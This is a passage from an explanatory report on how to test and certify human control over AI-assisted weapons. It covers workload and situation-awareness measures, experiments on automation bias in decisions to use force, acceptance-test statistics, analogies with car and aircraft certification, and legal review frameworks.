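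Real-time probes avoid freezing the exercise. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, the tester signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready and answers with the displays still on. Answer time indicates how easily the operator can recall or find the information, and the delay before accepting is a rough measure of workload. A tester can do this by radio during a live exercise. But a question such as "Is the helicopter in the line of fire?" may prompt the operator to look at the helicopter, preventing the mistake the tester hoped to observe.

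Self-rating is the cheapest method. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate the demands on their attention, the supply of attention they had available and how well they understood the situation. The score is:

understanding − (demand − supply)

An operator who gives 6 for understanding, 3 for demand and 5 for supply scores 6 − (3 − 5) = 8. But operators who fail to notice a boat don't know they missed it, so they may give themselves the same score as operators who saw it.

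Self-ratings can rise as performance falls. In Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues' *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian officer cadets watched video clips and decided whether to shoot. Most felt they had decided correctly even when they had not. They also made more mistakes with blurred footage than with clear footage, yet were more confident in those decisions.

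### How hard the crew is working

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. For performance, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure. Both pilots and soldiers use it. France's military health service chose it for a study of infantry leaders, *Impact of Multi-tasking Situations on the Dismounted Soldier's Cognitive Load*.

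Some researchers take a simple average of the six ratings. In the original version, operators also compare the aspects in all 15 possible pairs and choose which one in each pair contributed more to the workload. The number of times an operator chooses an aspect becomes its weight. The table gives invented answers for an air defence operator.

| Aspect | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 95 | 5 |
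| Time pressure | 95 | 4 |
| Effort | 80 | 3 |
| Frustration | 35 | 2 |
| Performance | 20 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |

The simple average of the NASA-TLX ratings is 55, and the weighted score is 79. The average is lower mainly because it counts physical demand equally with the other ratings, and the operator was sitting down. Under a requirement of "NASA-TLX below 60", the same console would pass on the simple average and fail on the weighted score, so the requirement has to specify which one to use.

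*A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload*, written by Vogl, Hayes and colleagues for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, covers the main alternatives. On the Bedford scale, operators give one number from 1 to 10 based on how much spare capacity they had. In the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), they rate time load, mental effort and stress as low, medium or high. Operators usually give all these ratings afterwards, so a rating for an otherwise quiet hour can miss four minutes of overload. Soldiers may also be reluctant to admit that they could not cope.

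A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The Government of Canada's *Future soldier technologies* (2020) describes trials in which soldiers pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration while finding their way across terrain. Slower responses and more missed vibrations indicate that the main task leaves less spare capacity. Researchers use the same method with car drivers. However, responding to the vibrations adds to the workload being measured. Some soldiers will ignore the button when they are busy, while others will neglect the main task, a risk few commanders would accept with live weapons.

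Physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, can be recorded continuously without interrupting participants. But heart rate also rises with heat, fear or climbing stairs, and this problem affected the workload estimates for the OFFSET swarm commanders.

A NATO research group, HFM-319, compared these options for soldiers on foot in *Measuring the Cognitive Load on the Soldier* (Hollands, Albentosa and colleagues, March 2025). The group found little research on moving soldiers in realistic settings, and concluded that all existing measures are difficult to use in large exercises with a lot of movement. Most measures work indoors when there is little movement. Testers are therefore better equipped to assess a Patriot crew in its control van than a soldier who launches an armed drone and then runs for cover.

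Hollands and colleagues recommend combining physiological measures, ratings and performance, but warn that the results will sometimes diverge. Suppose a new display lets a crew follow 12 tracks instead of 4. The crew may catch more wrong targets but also report a higher workload, because it has more useful work to do. Evaluators who looked only at the workload ratings would reject the better display.

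A low workload rating can also mislead. *Studying cognitive load in defence* links greater automation to "underload" and declining vigilance. A crew that has watched an empty sky for three hours may truthfully report a workload of 15 and then miss the first aircraft.

### What operators accept and reject

Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it or by observing how they use advice. Galliott and Wyatt asked junior officers what would affect their trust in autonomous weapons. Reliable, transparent decision-making and the ability to monitor the system properly mattered more than ease of use and the officers' feelings about the idea of such weapons. The survey also covered features such as ways to see what a robot plans to do, who authorised it, whether it has understood a command and how confident it is in its decisions. The answers can help a designer decide what to display,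 but they do not show whether the officers would notice when the robot was wrong.

Testers observe reliance by counting how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Psychologists call a persistent tendency to reject right advice algorithm aversion, the counterpart of automation bias. An accident investigation may not settle which mistake was responsible. Puscas blames the Vincennes shootdown partly on the crew's overconfidence in the Aegis system, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite it as an example of aversion, because Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. In an experiment, testers know which advice is wrong, so they can count both mistakes.

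Suppose a computer makes 100 recommendations about whether to attack, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Operators accept 85 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The operators accepted 60% of the computer's wrong recommendations, even though their overall agreement rate of 91% was close to ideal for a computer that is right 90% of the time. They made the right decision 89 times out of 100, accepting 85 correct recommendations and rejecting 4 wrong ones. The computer alone would have been right 90 times, so including a person made the results slightly worse. When these operators did object, they were wrong more often than right.

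Very different crews can produce the same 91%.

| Crew | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 91% | 99 |
| B (the example above) | 85 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 91% | 89 |
| C | 81 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 91% | 81 |

Crew A is an excellent safeguard, but crew C does more harm than good. As in the prediction test for the ship's gun, the project needs separate pass marks, here one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones.

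Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to radar operators, separates how well people can tell right from wrong advice from how willing they are to accept advice in general. The first quantity is:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z is the inverse of the Φ used in the rocket example, and turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For crew B, d′ = z(0.944) − z(0.60) ≈ 1.34. If an instructor told crew B to be more sceptical without giving it better information, d′ would stay about the same. The crew might accept 35% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, but it would also reject 15 of the 90 right ones instead of 5. A camera image that helped the crew recognise wrong recommendations would increase d′ and could reduce both kinds of error.

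Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that this approach suits an operator supervising one well-defined task, but not a team that must adapt as its goals change. They would also assess how well a machine anticipates what people need and responds usefully. For example, a fast warning may do harm if it interrupts a more urgent decision. With Pentagon support, they are developing a rubric with five criteria: ability, attention to human needs, collaboration, grasp of context and priority for shared goals. They still have to test it on people, so a project cannot yet use it as a pass mark.

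### Experiments with AI advice on the use of force

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow a robot's random advice. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, which participants did not know. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right.

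| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, participants did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them, even though it had told them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since participants changed 65.1% of their answers even when a machine with no human features displayed its disagreement in a text box. Designers therefore can't avoid the problem by removing human features. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement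 was random and gave them no information. This is another reason not to use confidence as a measure of situation awareness.

Participants resisted the advice somewhat. They were less likely to change a correct answer or to abandon a judgement that the people in the image were civilians. Holbrook and colleagues note that they did not try to reproduce real military image analysis. Their participants could not look for more evidence or find out that the robot was unreliable, whereas an air defence crew sometimes can.

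Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to find out who is most likely to rely too much on AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still undergoing testing, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a one-hour introduction to AI could make operators worse supervisors. However, "background" combined knowledge with familiarity and experience, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, so the survey provides little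 evidence about real experts.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. The paper's summary tables show that cadets changed their answer after 14% of the advice and the public after 23%, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Either way, cadets changed their answers about 40% less often. Cadets switched after 8.5% of advice from well-tested sources and 4.6% from sources still undergoing testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help.

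A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the public were worse at the task and so had more reason to accept help. In practice rounds without advice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to assign cadets at random to different courses and then test them on the same aircraft.

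The West Point results also show why a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what people do. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on general trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) but followed advice less often.

The Australian cadets took part in two rounds in 2024, 54 in the first and 27 in the second. Each cadet acted as a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which someone approached and took out a weapon, a camera or a phone. The clips had correct labels, wrong labels or no labels, and the labels resembled those of an AI system. The labels had no significant effect on the cadets' decisions, even in the second round, when the researchers blurred the footage to make the labels more useful. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

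The cadets' reports did not match their decisions. With blurred footage, 45% of responses about wrong labels described a negative effect on the decision, but the decisions showed no clear difference. Either the cadets misjudged their own behaviour or the experiment was too small to detect the effect. Each set of blurred clips produced only about 54 decisions for each kind of label, so a gap of 15 percentage points could easily have been chance.

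Like the 91% example, this experiment's accuracy figures are easy to misread, and the misreading would change a legal adviser's conclusions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that, with clear footage, cadets were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot, and infer that the cadets hesitated to shoot. But the study's statistical model suggests that they shot too readily. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, it estimates that 94% of decisions were correct if the person carried a rifle but only 32% if the person carried an unusually shaped camera, which means the cadets usually shot the person with the camera. The results are consistent if 96% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct and 69% is the share of decisions to shoot that were correct. In that case, almost a third of the cadets' shots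 were at someone without a weapon.

Differences in the evidence available to participants may explain much of the difference in the results.

| Experiment | Participants' own evidence | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of a symbol seen for 0.65 seconds | Most people gave way when the robot disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues | An aircraft's shape, sometimes partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds to decide | A minority changed their answers |
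| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | A person in view for up to 20 seconds | No significant effect |

The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but it fits the Tornado case, in which the Patriot crew had almost no information except the system's own symbol. If it is right, giving operators an independent view of the target would improve human control more than warning them about automation bias.

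None of these experiments used trained operators of the system concerned. The participants in the simulated drone strikes and the nine-country survey were civilians. The West Point and Australian participants were future officers, and only 10 of the 81 Australians had ever operated a remote weapon, including in training. Galliott and Wyatt surveyed officers but did not test them. Hawley watched trained Patriot crews during Army training and test events rather than in a controlled experiment. The experiments are therefore useful for identifying which mistakes to test for, but not for estimating the error rate of a particular weapon and crew.

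### How many trials an acceptance test needs

The 59 trials in the rocket example come from a short calculation, in which n is the number of successes in a row:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4

For a required rate of 99%, the same calculation gives 299.

Crews with a true success rate of 99% have only a 55% chance of completing the 59-trial test without a mistake, so nearly half the time the test would reject a system that is much better than required. A longer test that allows some failures would reject such systems less often.

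| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that crews with a true rate of 99% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

Each of these tests gives 95% confidence in a rate of at least 95%, but only if the project chooses which one to use before the trials begin. If it plans 59 trials but extends the test to 93 after one failure and to 124 after a second, a system below the required rate has several chances to pass.

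Small tests of individual crews are much weaker. Under the Patriot requirements suggested earlier, each crew must reject at least nine of ten false alerts. A crew that rejects 70% of false alerts in the long run would still pass about 15% of the time, while a crew that rejects 90% would fail about 26% of the time. Such a test can identify crews who need more training, but it can't establish that a particular crew is reliable.

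The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Repeated trials by the same crew don't meet this assumption. Suppose that nine crews in ten understand a firing mode and always stop the wrong attack, while one in ten misunderstands it and never does. The overall success rate is 90%. If testers run ten trials with each of six crews, the chance of a perfect 60 out of 60 is the chance that all six crews understand the mode, which is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With 60 different crews and one trial each, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%.

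Real crews differ less sharply, but the problem remains. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a repeated test is worth by dividing the number of trials by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of trials per crew and r is the correlation between results from the same crew. With ten trials per crew and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 60 trials give about as much information as 21 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a success rate of about 87% instead of 95%. Crews also learn from one trial to the next, and results are also correlated when different crews repeat the same few scenarios. Similarly, the 2,360 aircraft identifications at West Point include repeated identifications by the same cadets, so they give less information than one identification from each of 2,360 cadets would. Kahn and colleagues adjust for differences between individuals in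 their statistical tests.

Wrong recommendations are also rare, which makes it hard to measure how operators respond to them. In the example with 100 recommendations, only ten tested whether operators would notice an error. Accepting six of those ten is compatible with a true acceptance rate for wrong recommendations anywhere from 26% to 88%. To see operators reject 59 wrong recommendations in a row, testers would need about 590 recommendations in the same mix.

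Making half the recommendations wrong could save testers time but would change the behaviour they are trying to measure. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Crews who see a mistake every few minutes become suspicious, as the Australian cadets did. They may then pass the test but, in service, accept the system's first wrong recommendation after it has worked faultlessly for months.

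One solution is to give each crew a long session with a realistic mix and a single wrong recommendation at an unpredictable moment, then count only the crew's decision on that recommendation. This keeps wrong recommendations rare and makes the trials close to independent, but it requires 59 crews. An army that can't supply that many could accept a more modest claim. If it tested 29 crews and none failed, it could be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 90%.

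### Whether any score marks a limit

Besides the workload limits of 70% of the operator's time (Cummings and Mitchell) and 60 out of 100 (the OFFSET team), researchers in the 1980s suggested that a SWAT score of around 40 out of 100 was a warning of overload. On the Bedford scale, which has built-in limits, ratings of 1 to 3 mean that the workload is satisfactory, 4 to 6 that it is tolerable, 7 to 9 that it is too high, and 10 that the operator had to abandon the task.

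These figures are useful warnings but poor grounds for declaring that a person has control. They measure different things, so 60 on one scale does not correspond to 60 on another. D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues (2024) write in *Real-time neurophysiological and subjective indices of cognitive engagement in high-speed flight* that there is no single definition or direct measure of workload. Two operators may rate the same workload differently, one as "tolerable" and the other as "too high". Both overload and boredom can lead to mistakes, but the bored crew watching the empty sky would meet a requirement that set only an upper limit on workload.

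A project can still find a limit for one weapon and task by raising the load until crews start missing wrong attacks. Suppose it gets these invented results:

| Strike requests per hour | Average NASA-TLX score | Wrong attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 97% |
| 15 | 61 | 95% |
| 20 | 70 | 81% |

If the project requires 95%, the limit is 15 requests an hour, taken from the last column. The workload score isn't needed to set that limit, but it becomes useful once the weapon is in service, when wrong attacks are too rare to count. If crews at a new base report an average workload score of 70 with only 12 requests an hour, something about the base is making the task harder, and the commander should reduce the load or repeat the test. The link between a score of 70 and missed attacks would hold only for similar crews doing the same task.

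Researchers who use these instruments can reply that they rarely need a limit, because they mostly compare designs. If the same 20 operators try two consoles, half starting with each, every operator applies the same standard to both, so it matters little what any one of them means by a score of 60. A 15-point difference between the consoles may then be clear with far fewer people than an acceptance test requires.

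Comparing two consoles can show which is better, but the better one may still be inadequate. If crews stop 40% of wrong attacks with one and 60% with the other, the comparison favors the second but doesn't show that it is good enough to field. A project could instead require the new system to perform no worse than one already in service. That is reasonable if the older system has passed a demanding test. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army would probably have chosen Patriot as its standard, but Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

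## How cars and aircraft are certified with a human in control

A weapon project without a sound benchmark could borrow a method from industries that already approve machines on the understanding that a person can step in. Participants in NATO's Berlin workshop pointed to ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, and Puscas also draws lessons on controllability from vehicle automation. The car standard attaches percentages to human control. Airliners come under a separate rule on cockpit equipment, which sets no percentages but requires a much closer look at how the crew works.

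### How carmakers rate controllability

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILs*, describe applying it to an electric motor that sits inside a car's wheel. For each malfunction in each driving situation, engineers rate three factors:

- severity, or how badly the malfunction could injure someone;
- exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous;
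- controllability, or how likely the driver and other people at risk are to avoid the harm.

Together, the ratings set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous design and testing, and its target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. The table gives the levels for malfunctions that could kill someone.

| Share of driving time spent in the dangerous situation | C1: at least 99% of drivers avoid harm | C2: 90% to 99% | C3: fewer than 90% |
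|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | B | C | D |
| 1% to 10% | A | B | C |
| Less than 1% | None | A | B |
| Very low | None | None | A |

A further class, C0, covers malfunctions that practically anyone can control, and these need no level.

Suppose a power-steering motor could suddenly turn the wheels by itself on a motorway. If the motor is too strong for most drivers to resist, the steering needs level D. If designers limit its force so that 95% of drivers can stay in their lane, level C is enough. A function rated C3 is therefore still allowed, but its electronics have to be reliable enough to make up for what drivers cannot do.

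A test in which all 20 drivers succeed is enough to support a C2 rating under the standard's guidance. This practice comes from RESPONSE 3, a European code for driver assistance systems. By the calculation used earlier for weapon crews, 20 successes out of 20 give 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers could cope, which is below the 90% that defines C2. Showing that 99% could cope would take about 300 drivers with no failures, so engineers commonly rely on expert judgement to choose between C1 and C2.

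A controllability rating applies to one malfunction in one situation. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa, 2015), expert riders rated malfunctions on real motorcycles. They rated unintended acceleration from C0 to C3, depending on its strength. Every rider rated unintended deceleration in a turn C0 at every level. The riders largely agreed with one another, but their agreement is weak evidence of how a novice would cope.

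Automation complicates the ratings because a driver who has stopped watching the road may react too late to a fault that an attentive driver would catch. According to *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), the current way of classifying risk does not account for automation's influence.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it would not have addressed the main problem in the Tornado shootdown either, where Patriot's computer correctly applied criteria that were too broad. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that cause harm while working as designed, including through foreseeable misuse. TNO (2025) discusses both standards in a report on mode confusion, the kind of mistake that apparently led to the F/A-18 shootdown. A weapon standard would need to cover both malfunctions and harm caused by systems working as designed.

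### What an aircraft maker has to show

The European rule for airliner cockpits is paragraph 25.1302 of the specifications issued by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a matching rule in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), to reduce the errors that cockpit design causes and help crews manage the rest. The European, American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities have since agreed on a guidance paper through CATA, their joint group on large transport aircraft.

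Under EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023), the maker must show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can do their tasks safely. This means that:

- pilots have the controls and information they need, in a clear form they can use as quickly as the task demands;
- pilots can tell what effect their actions have, where safety depends on it;
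- the equipment behaves predictably and lets pilots intervene in a way that suits the task;
- pilots can manage the errors that the maker can reasonably expect, as far as practicable.

Most of NATO's six dimensions have a counterpart here, and the wording is no more numerical. But EASA's guidance also explains how a manufacturer should produce the evidence. The manufacturer lists every control, display and system behaviour that involves the crew, and explains what each is for. A stated purpose such as "enhance situational awareness" is too vague, because very different displays could do that. Items that are new, complex or closely linked to other systems need more scrutiny. The manufacturer then identifies the requirements that apply to each item and proposes how to show compliance with each requirement.

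For the items that need the most scrutiny, pilots usually work through realistic scenarios in a simulator or aircraft. EASA usually accepts three to five crew members, never just one, and they must represent future users. The maker trains them properly, so that their mistakes are unlikely to come from a lack of training, but does not tell them which failures to expect. Observers record hesitations and unexpected strategies as well as errors, then ask the pilots about their reasoning. EASA does not accept questionnaires alone, because pilots may be unaware of some of their errors. It also draws no direct conclusion about compliance from workload ratings.

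The maker analyses each error, including whether anyone noticed and recovered from it, and decides whether to change the design, the procedures or the training. One test at the end of development is generally not enough.

Five pilots are too few to establish an error rate, since five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 55%. They are much better at exposing common problems. A display that confuses half of all pilots will almost certainly trouble at least one of the five, but the test will probably miss a problem that affects one in ten. In its earlier guidance, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA acknowledged that no validated method could reliably predict the probability of crew errors, and that setting a pass mark for their frequency was not feasible. It added that a test without errors might only mean that the scenarios were too simple.

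Small tests are easier to accept because they are only one of several safeguards. Pilots need licences, airlines follow operating rules, and manufacturers can compare a new design with one authorities have already approved. But the earlier guidance warned that two features approved separately may be incompatible in the same cockpit. Automatic mode and launchers on standby proved to be such a combination in the F/A-18 shootdown.

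### EASA's guidance on AI

EASA's concept paper on AI groups systems partly by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, make decisions automatically under human oversight. The human-factors objectives for Level 2 include supporting the user's situation awareness, sharing the system's picture of events with the user, and asking the user to cross-check decisions that procedures require a person to validate. A proposed third issue of the paper, released for comment, also covers Level 3 (advanced automation) and systems that learn by trial and error.

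EASA began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, open for comment for three months, covered AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. EASA (2026) still described the third issue of the concept paper as "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference. Weapon engineers can borrow the concept paper's objectives, but there is not yet a long record of human-AI teams approved under them.

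### An abort function as a controllability test

For a weapon, a controllability test of the requirement "the operator can abort an engagement" would measure how many operators stop a wrong engagement in time.

Suppose that an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target. Six seconds after launch, data from a second radar shows that the target took off from a friendly airfield. The interceptor needs three seconds to break off, which leaves the operator 20 − 6 − 3 = 11 seconds to notice the new information, decide and send the command. The test might look like this, with all figures invented:

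| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | 59 operators, chosen at random from the units that will use the weapon, who qualified within the past year and had no part in developing it |
| Scenario | A two-hour watch with nine genuine engagements and one wrong one, at a time the operator cannot predict |
| Pass mark for wrong engagements | All 59 operators make the interceptor break off before it reaches the aircraft |
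| Pass mark for genuine engagements | Operators abort no more than 5% |
| Evidence | Recordings of the displays and commands, followed by an interview with each operator |
| Operating conditions | No more than four tracks at once, a working link to the second radar, no jamming, and the software version tested |

A perfect result would support the claim that operators stop at least 95% of such engagements under those conditions. With only 20 operators, as in the car test, a perfect result would not rule out one wrong engagement in seven going ahead.

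In its aircraft guidance, EASA does not accept a switch's position as sufficient feedback when pilots need to know how the system actually responded. The weapon's console should likewise distinguish between "abort sent" and "interceptor has broken off", or the operator may look away when the interceptor has not broken off.

The car standard suggests that if a test doesn't show that operators can stop enough of a weapon's errors, engineers could make those errors rarer. For example, if a weapon would launch at a friendly aircraft once in 1,000 launches, and the armed force will accept hitting one in 10,000, operators have to stop 90% of the wrong engagements. If the test supports a figure of only 85%, engineers could improve target identification until the weapon makes this mistake only once in 1,500 launches.

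People who hold the ethical view of human control would reject part of this exchange. Under the car standard's logic, sufficiently reliable electronics can make up for a driver who has no control. A weapon that almost never chose a wrong target could meet the same limit on accidents without a useful abort function. A weapon standard would therefore also need a minimum level of controllability, however much the machine improved.

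### Where the analogy with weapons breaks down

Carmakers can estimate exposure from how people drive, but the traffic around a weapon depends on the war. Civil authorities can also learn from accidents across millions of flights, whereas US Patriot units had only 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Pilots must keep their licences current, but Patriot crews served short postings and had no such safeguard.

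A more serious difference is that drivers and civil pilots face no opponent. Rule 25.1302 assumes that pilots act in good faith, and EASA's earlier guidance did not require makers to consider errors caused by violence or threats of violence. Weapon crews work under those conditions. An enemy who learns that operators abort when a target seems to come from a friendly airfield could route drones past that airfield. The operators might then abort the engagements they most need to complete, even though they passed the test.

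The risks also fall on different people. A pilot is aboard the aircraft, and ISO 26262 takes into account whether a pedestrian could jump out of the way. Civilians near a target can rarely do so, and no aviation-style regulator represents them when an armed force sets its pass marks. A programme could easily set a strict limit on wrongly aborting an interception, which may leave the operator's own base to be hit, and a lenient one on failing to abort a wrong interception, which may kill strangers.

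Finally, armed forces change weapons quickly. An aircraft maker that changes an approved cockpit has to reassess the affected items and how they fit with the rest of the cockpit. Less than two weeks after the Tornado was lost, commanders introduced the launcher arrangement that contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. Nobody could have assembled 59 operators for every such change during a war, but a smaller test with five crews might still have revealed what happened when someone ordered a launcher to ready status.

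Defenders of certification can reply that these differences weaken an approval much more than a rejection. Operators who cannot stop wrong engagements in a simulator with clear displays and no jamming are unlikely to do better under attack. Rejecting a bad design also takes far fewer test participants than approving a good one. If operators had a true success rate of 95%, three or more failures in five attempts would occur less than once in 800 tests. An authority that saw this result could reject the design after a day's testing, without having to predict combat conditions.

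This reply works for faults that appear in all conditions, such as an abort command that arrives too late or a firing mode hidden in a menu. It is less convincing for boredom, because a short, eventful test may keep operators more alert than a real watch. The favourable conditions would therefore have to include several uneventful hours before the wrong engagement begins.

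## Whether human control can be certified or only judged in use

Some researchers would have an authority certify a weapon and its operators together for a stated context, although conditions in war can quickly diverge from those of the trial. Others hold that control is a legal and moral judgement that people have to make about each use. The states that negotiated over autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2026 mostly took the second approach.

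### Certifying the operator and the weapon together

Mary Cummings, whose experiments with Tomahawk missiles and armed drones appeared earlier, told NATO's 2021 workshop that there is no meaningful human control at the tactical level. She proposed that an authority certify the combination of human and machine as good enough for a context. She had already suggested changing the term in the title of a 2019 article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?*

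Her experiments, in which operators accepted wrong advice and lost track of drones, support part of the claim. If crews rarely have the control that campaigners ask for, a rule demanding it will produce paperwork without giving them that control. A certificate would at least be based on how often the crew and weapon together attack the wrong target.

The proposal avoids some awkward measurements, since an authority that counts wrong attacks doesn't need to measure freedom of choice. But, as with the car standard, a reliable enough machine could pass even if its operator never stopped a wrong attack, so the authority would need a separate pass mark for operators.

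"Context" is harder to define. A certificate for "land warfare" would be too broad, since it would cover both open fields and cities, while one for a particular valley in a particular month would expire before the army could use it. Somebody has to decide which differences between settings matter, and tests can only partly settle that. Trials can show that crews miss more mistakes in streets than in fields, but not how many misses are too many where families live.

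### Rules that link the context to a level of control

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini treat the amount of control a weapon needs as a normative question for ethics and law. They give the human three roles: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, to be accountable for the attack, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Error rates are relevant mainly to the fail-safe role.

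One proposal is a set of if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission and its targets, the environment, and how the weapon processes information and acts. The "then" part gives the required level of control, on a scale adapted from Sharkey's five levels. The strictest levels apply by default, and a looser one applies only where states have agreed on an exception. The rules in the table are invented examples that follow this pattern.

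| If | Then |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun defends against missiles on the open sea | An operator supervises and can veto |
| A munition hunts radars in uninhabited desert | An operator sets the area and time, watches, and can veto |
| The same munition could reach a town | A person selects each target after deliberating |
| The weapon attacks people | A person selects each target, whatever the environment |

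Scouts or engineers can check most of the left-hand column, while states decide what goes in the right-hand column. The boundaries between rows cause problems. A lorry carrying a radar at 60 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in ten minutes, so it can move from the conditions in the second row to those in the third while the munition is in the air. The commander would have to apply the strictest row that the target could reach during the flight. States would also have to agree on how many houses count as a town.

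Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, focuses more on what a commander must be able to do before an attack. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) combines five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering means matching a weapon and its settings to a target. Context control means influencing the surroundings in which the weapon will act. A commander who understands the weapon and the place, chooses suitable settings and closes a road to traffic can predict the effects much better than one who does none of this. The law of attack requires prediction because commanders are judged on what they could expect when they decided.

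The 2020 report by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published jointly with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, leaves more to planners. They choose a mix of limits on the weapon, limits on its environment and supervision for the circumstances. In an empty sea, a time limit and an area limit might be enough. Near a village, planners might have to add barriers, warnings and an operator who can intervene. This approach suits a wider range of weapons than a fixed list of rules, but it is harder to inspect, because the inspector can't just look up the right mix in a table. Planners have to give reasons for their choices, and the inspector has to be able to challenge them.

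### What a legal review examines

International law already requires one kind of check before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which gave the British NGO its name, obliges states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty applies during study, development, acquisition and adoption, so a state should begin the review before it has the weapon. Reviewers ask whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. They check whether a treaty bans it outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target.

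Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that these reviews are a legal obligation for many states. States that have not joined the protocol, including the United States and Türkiye, do not have this obligation. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result.

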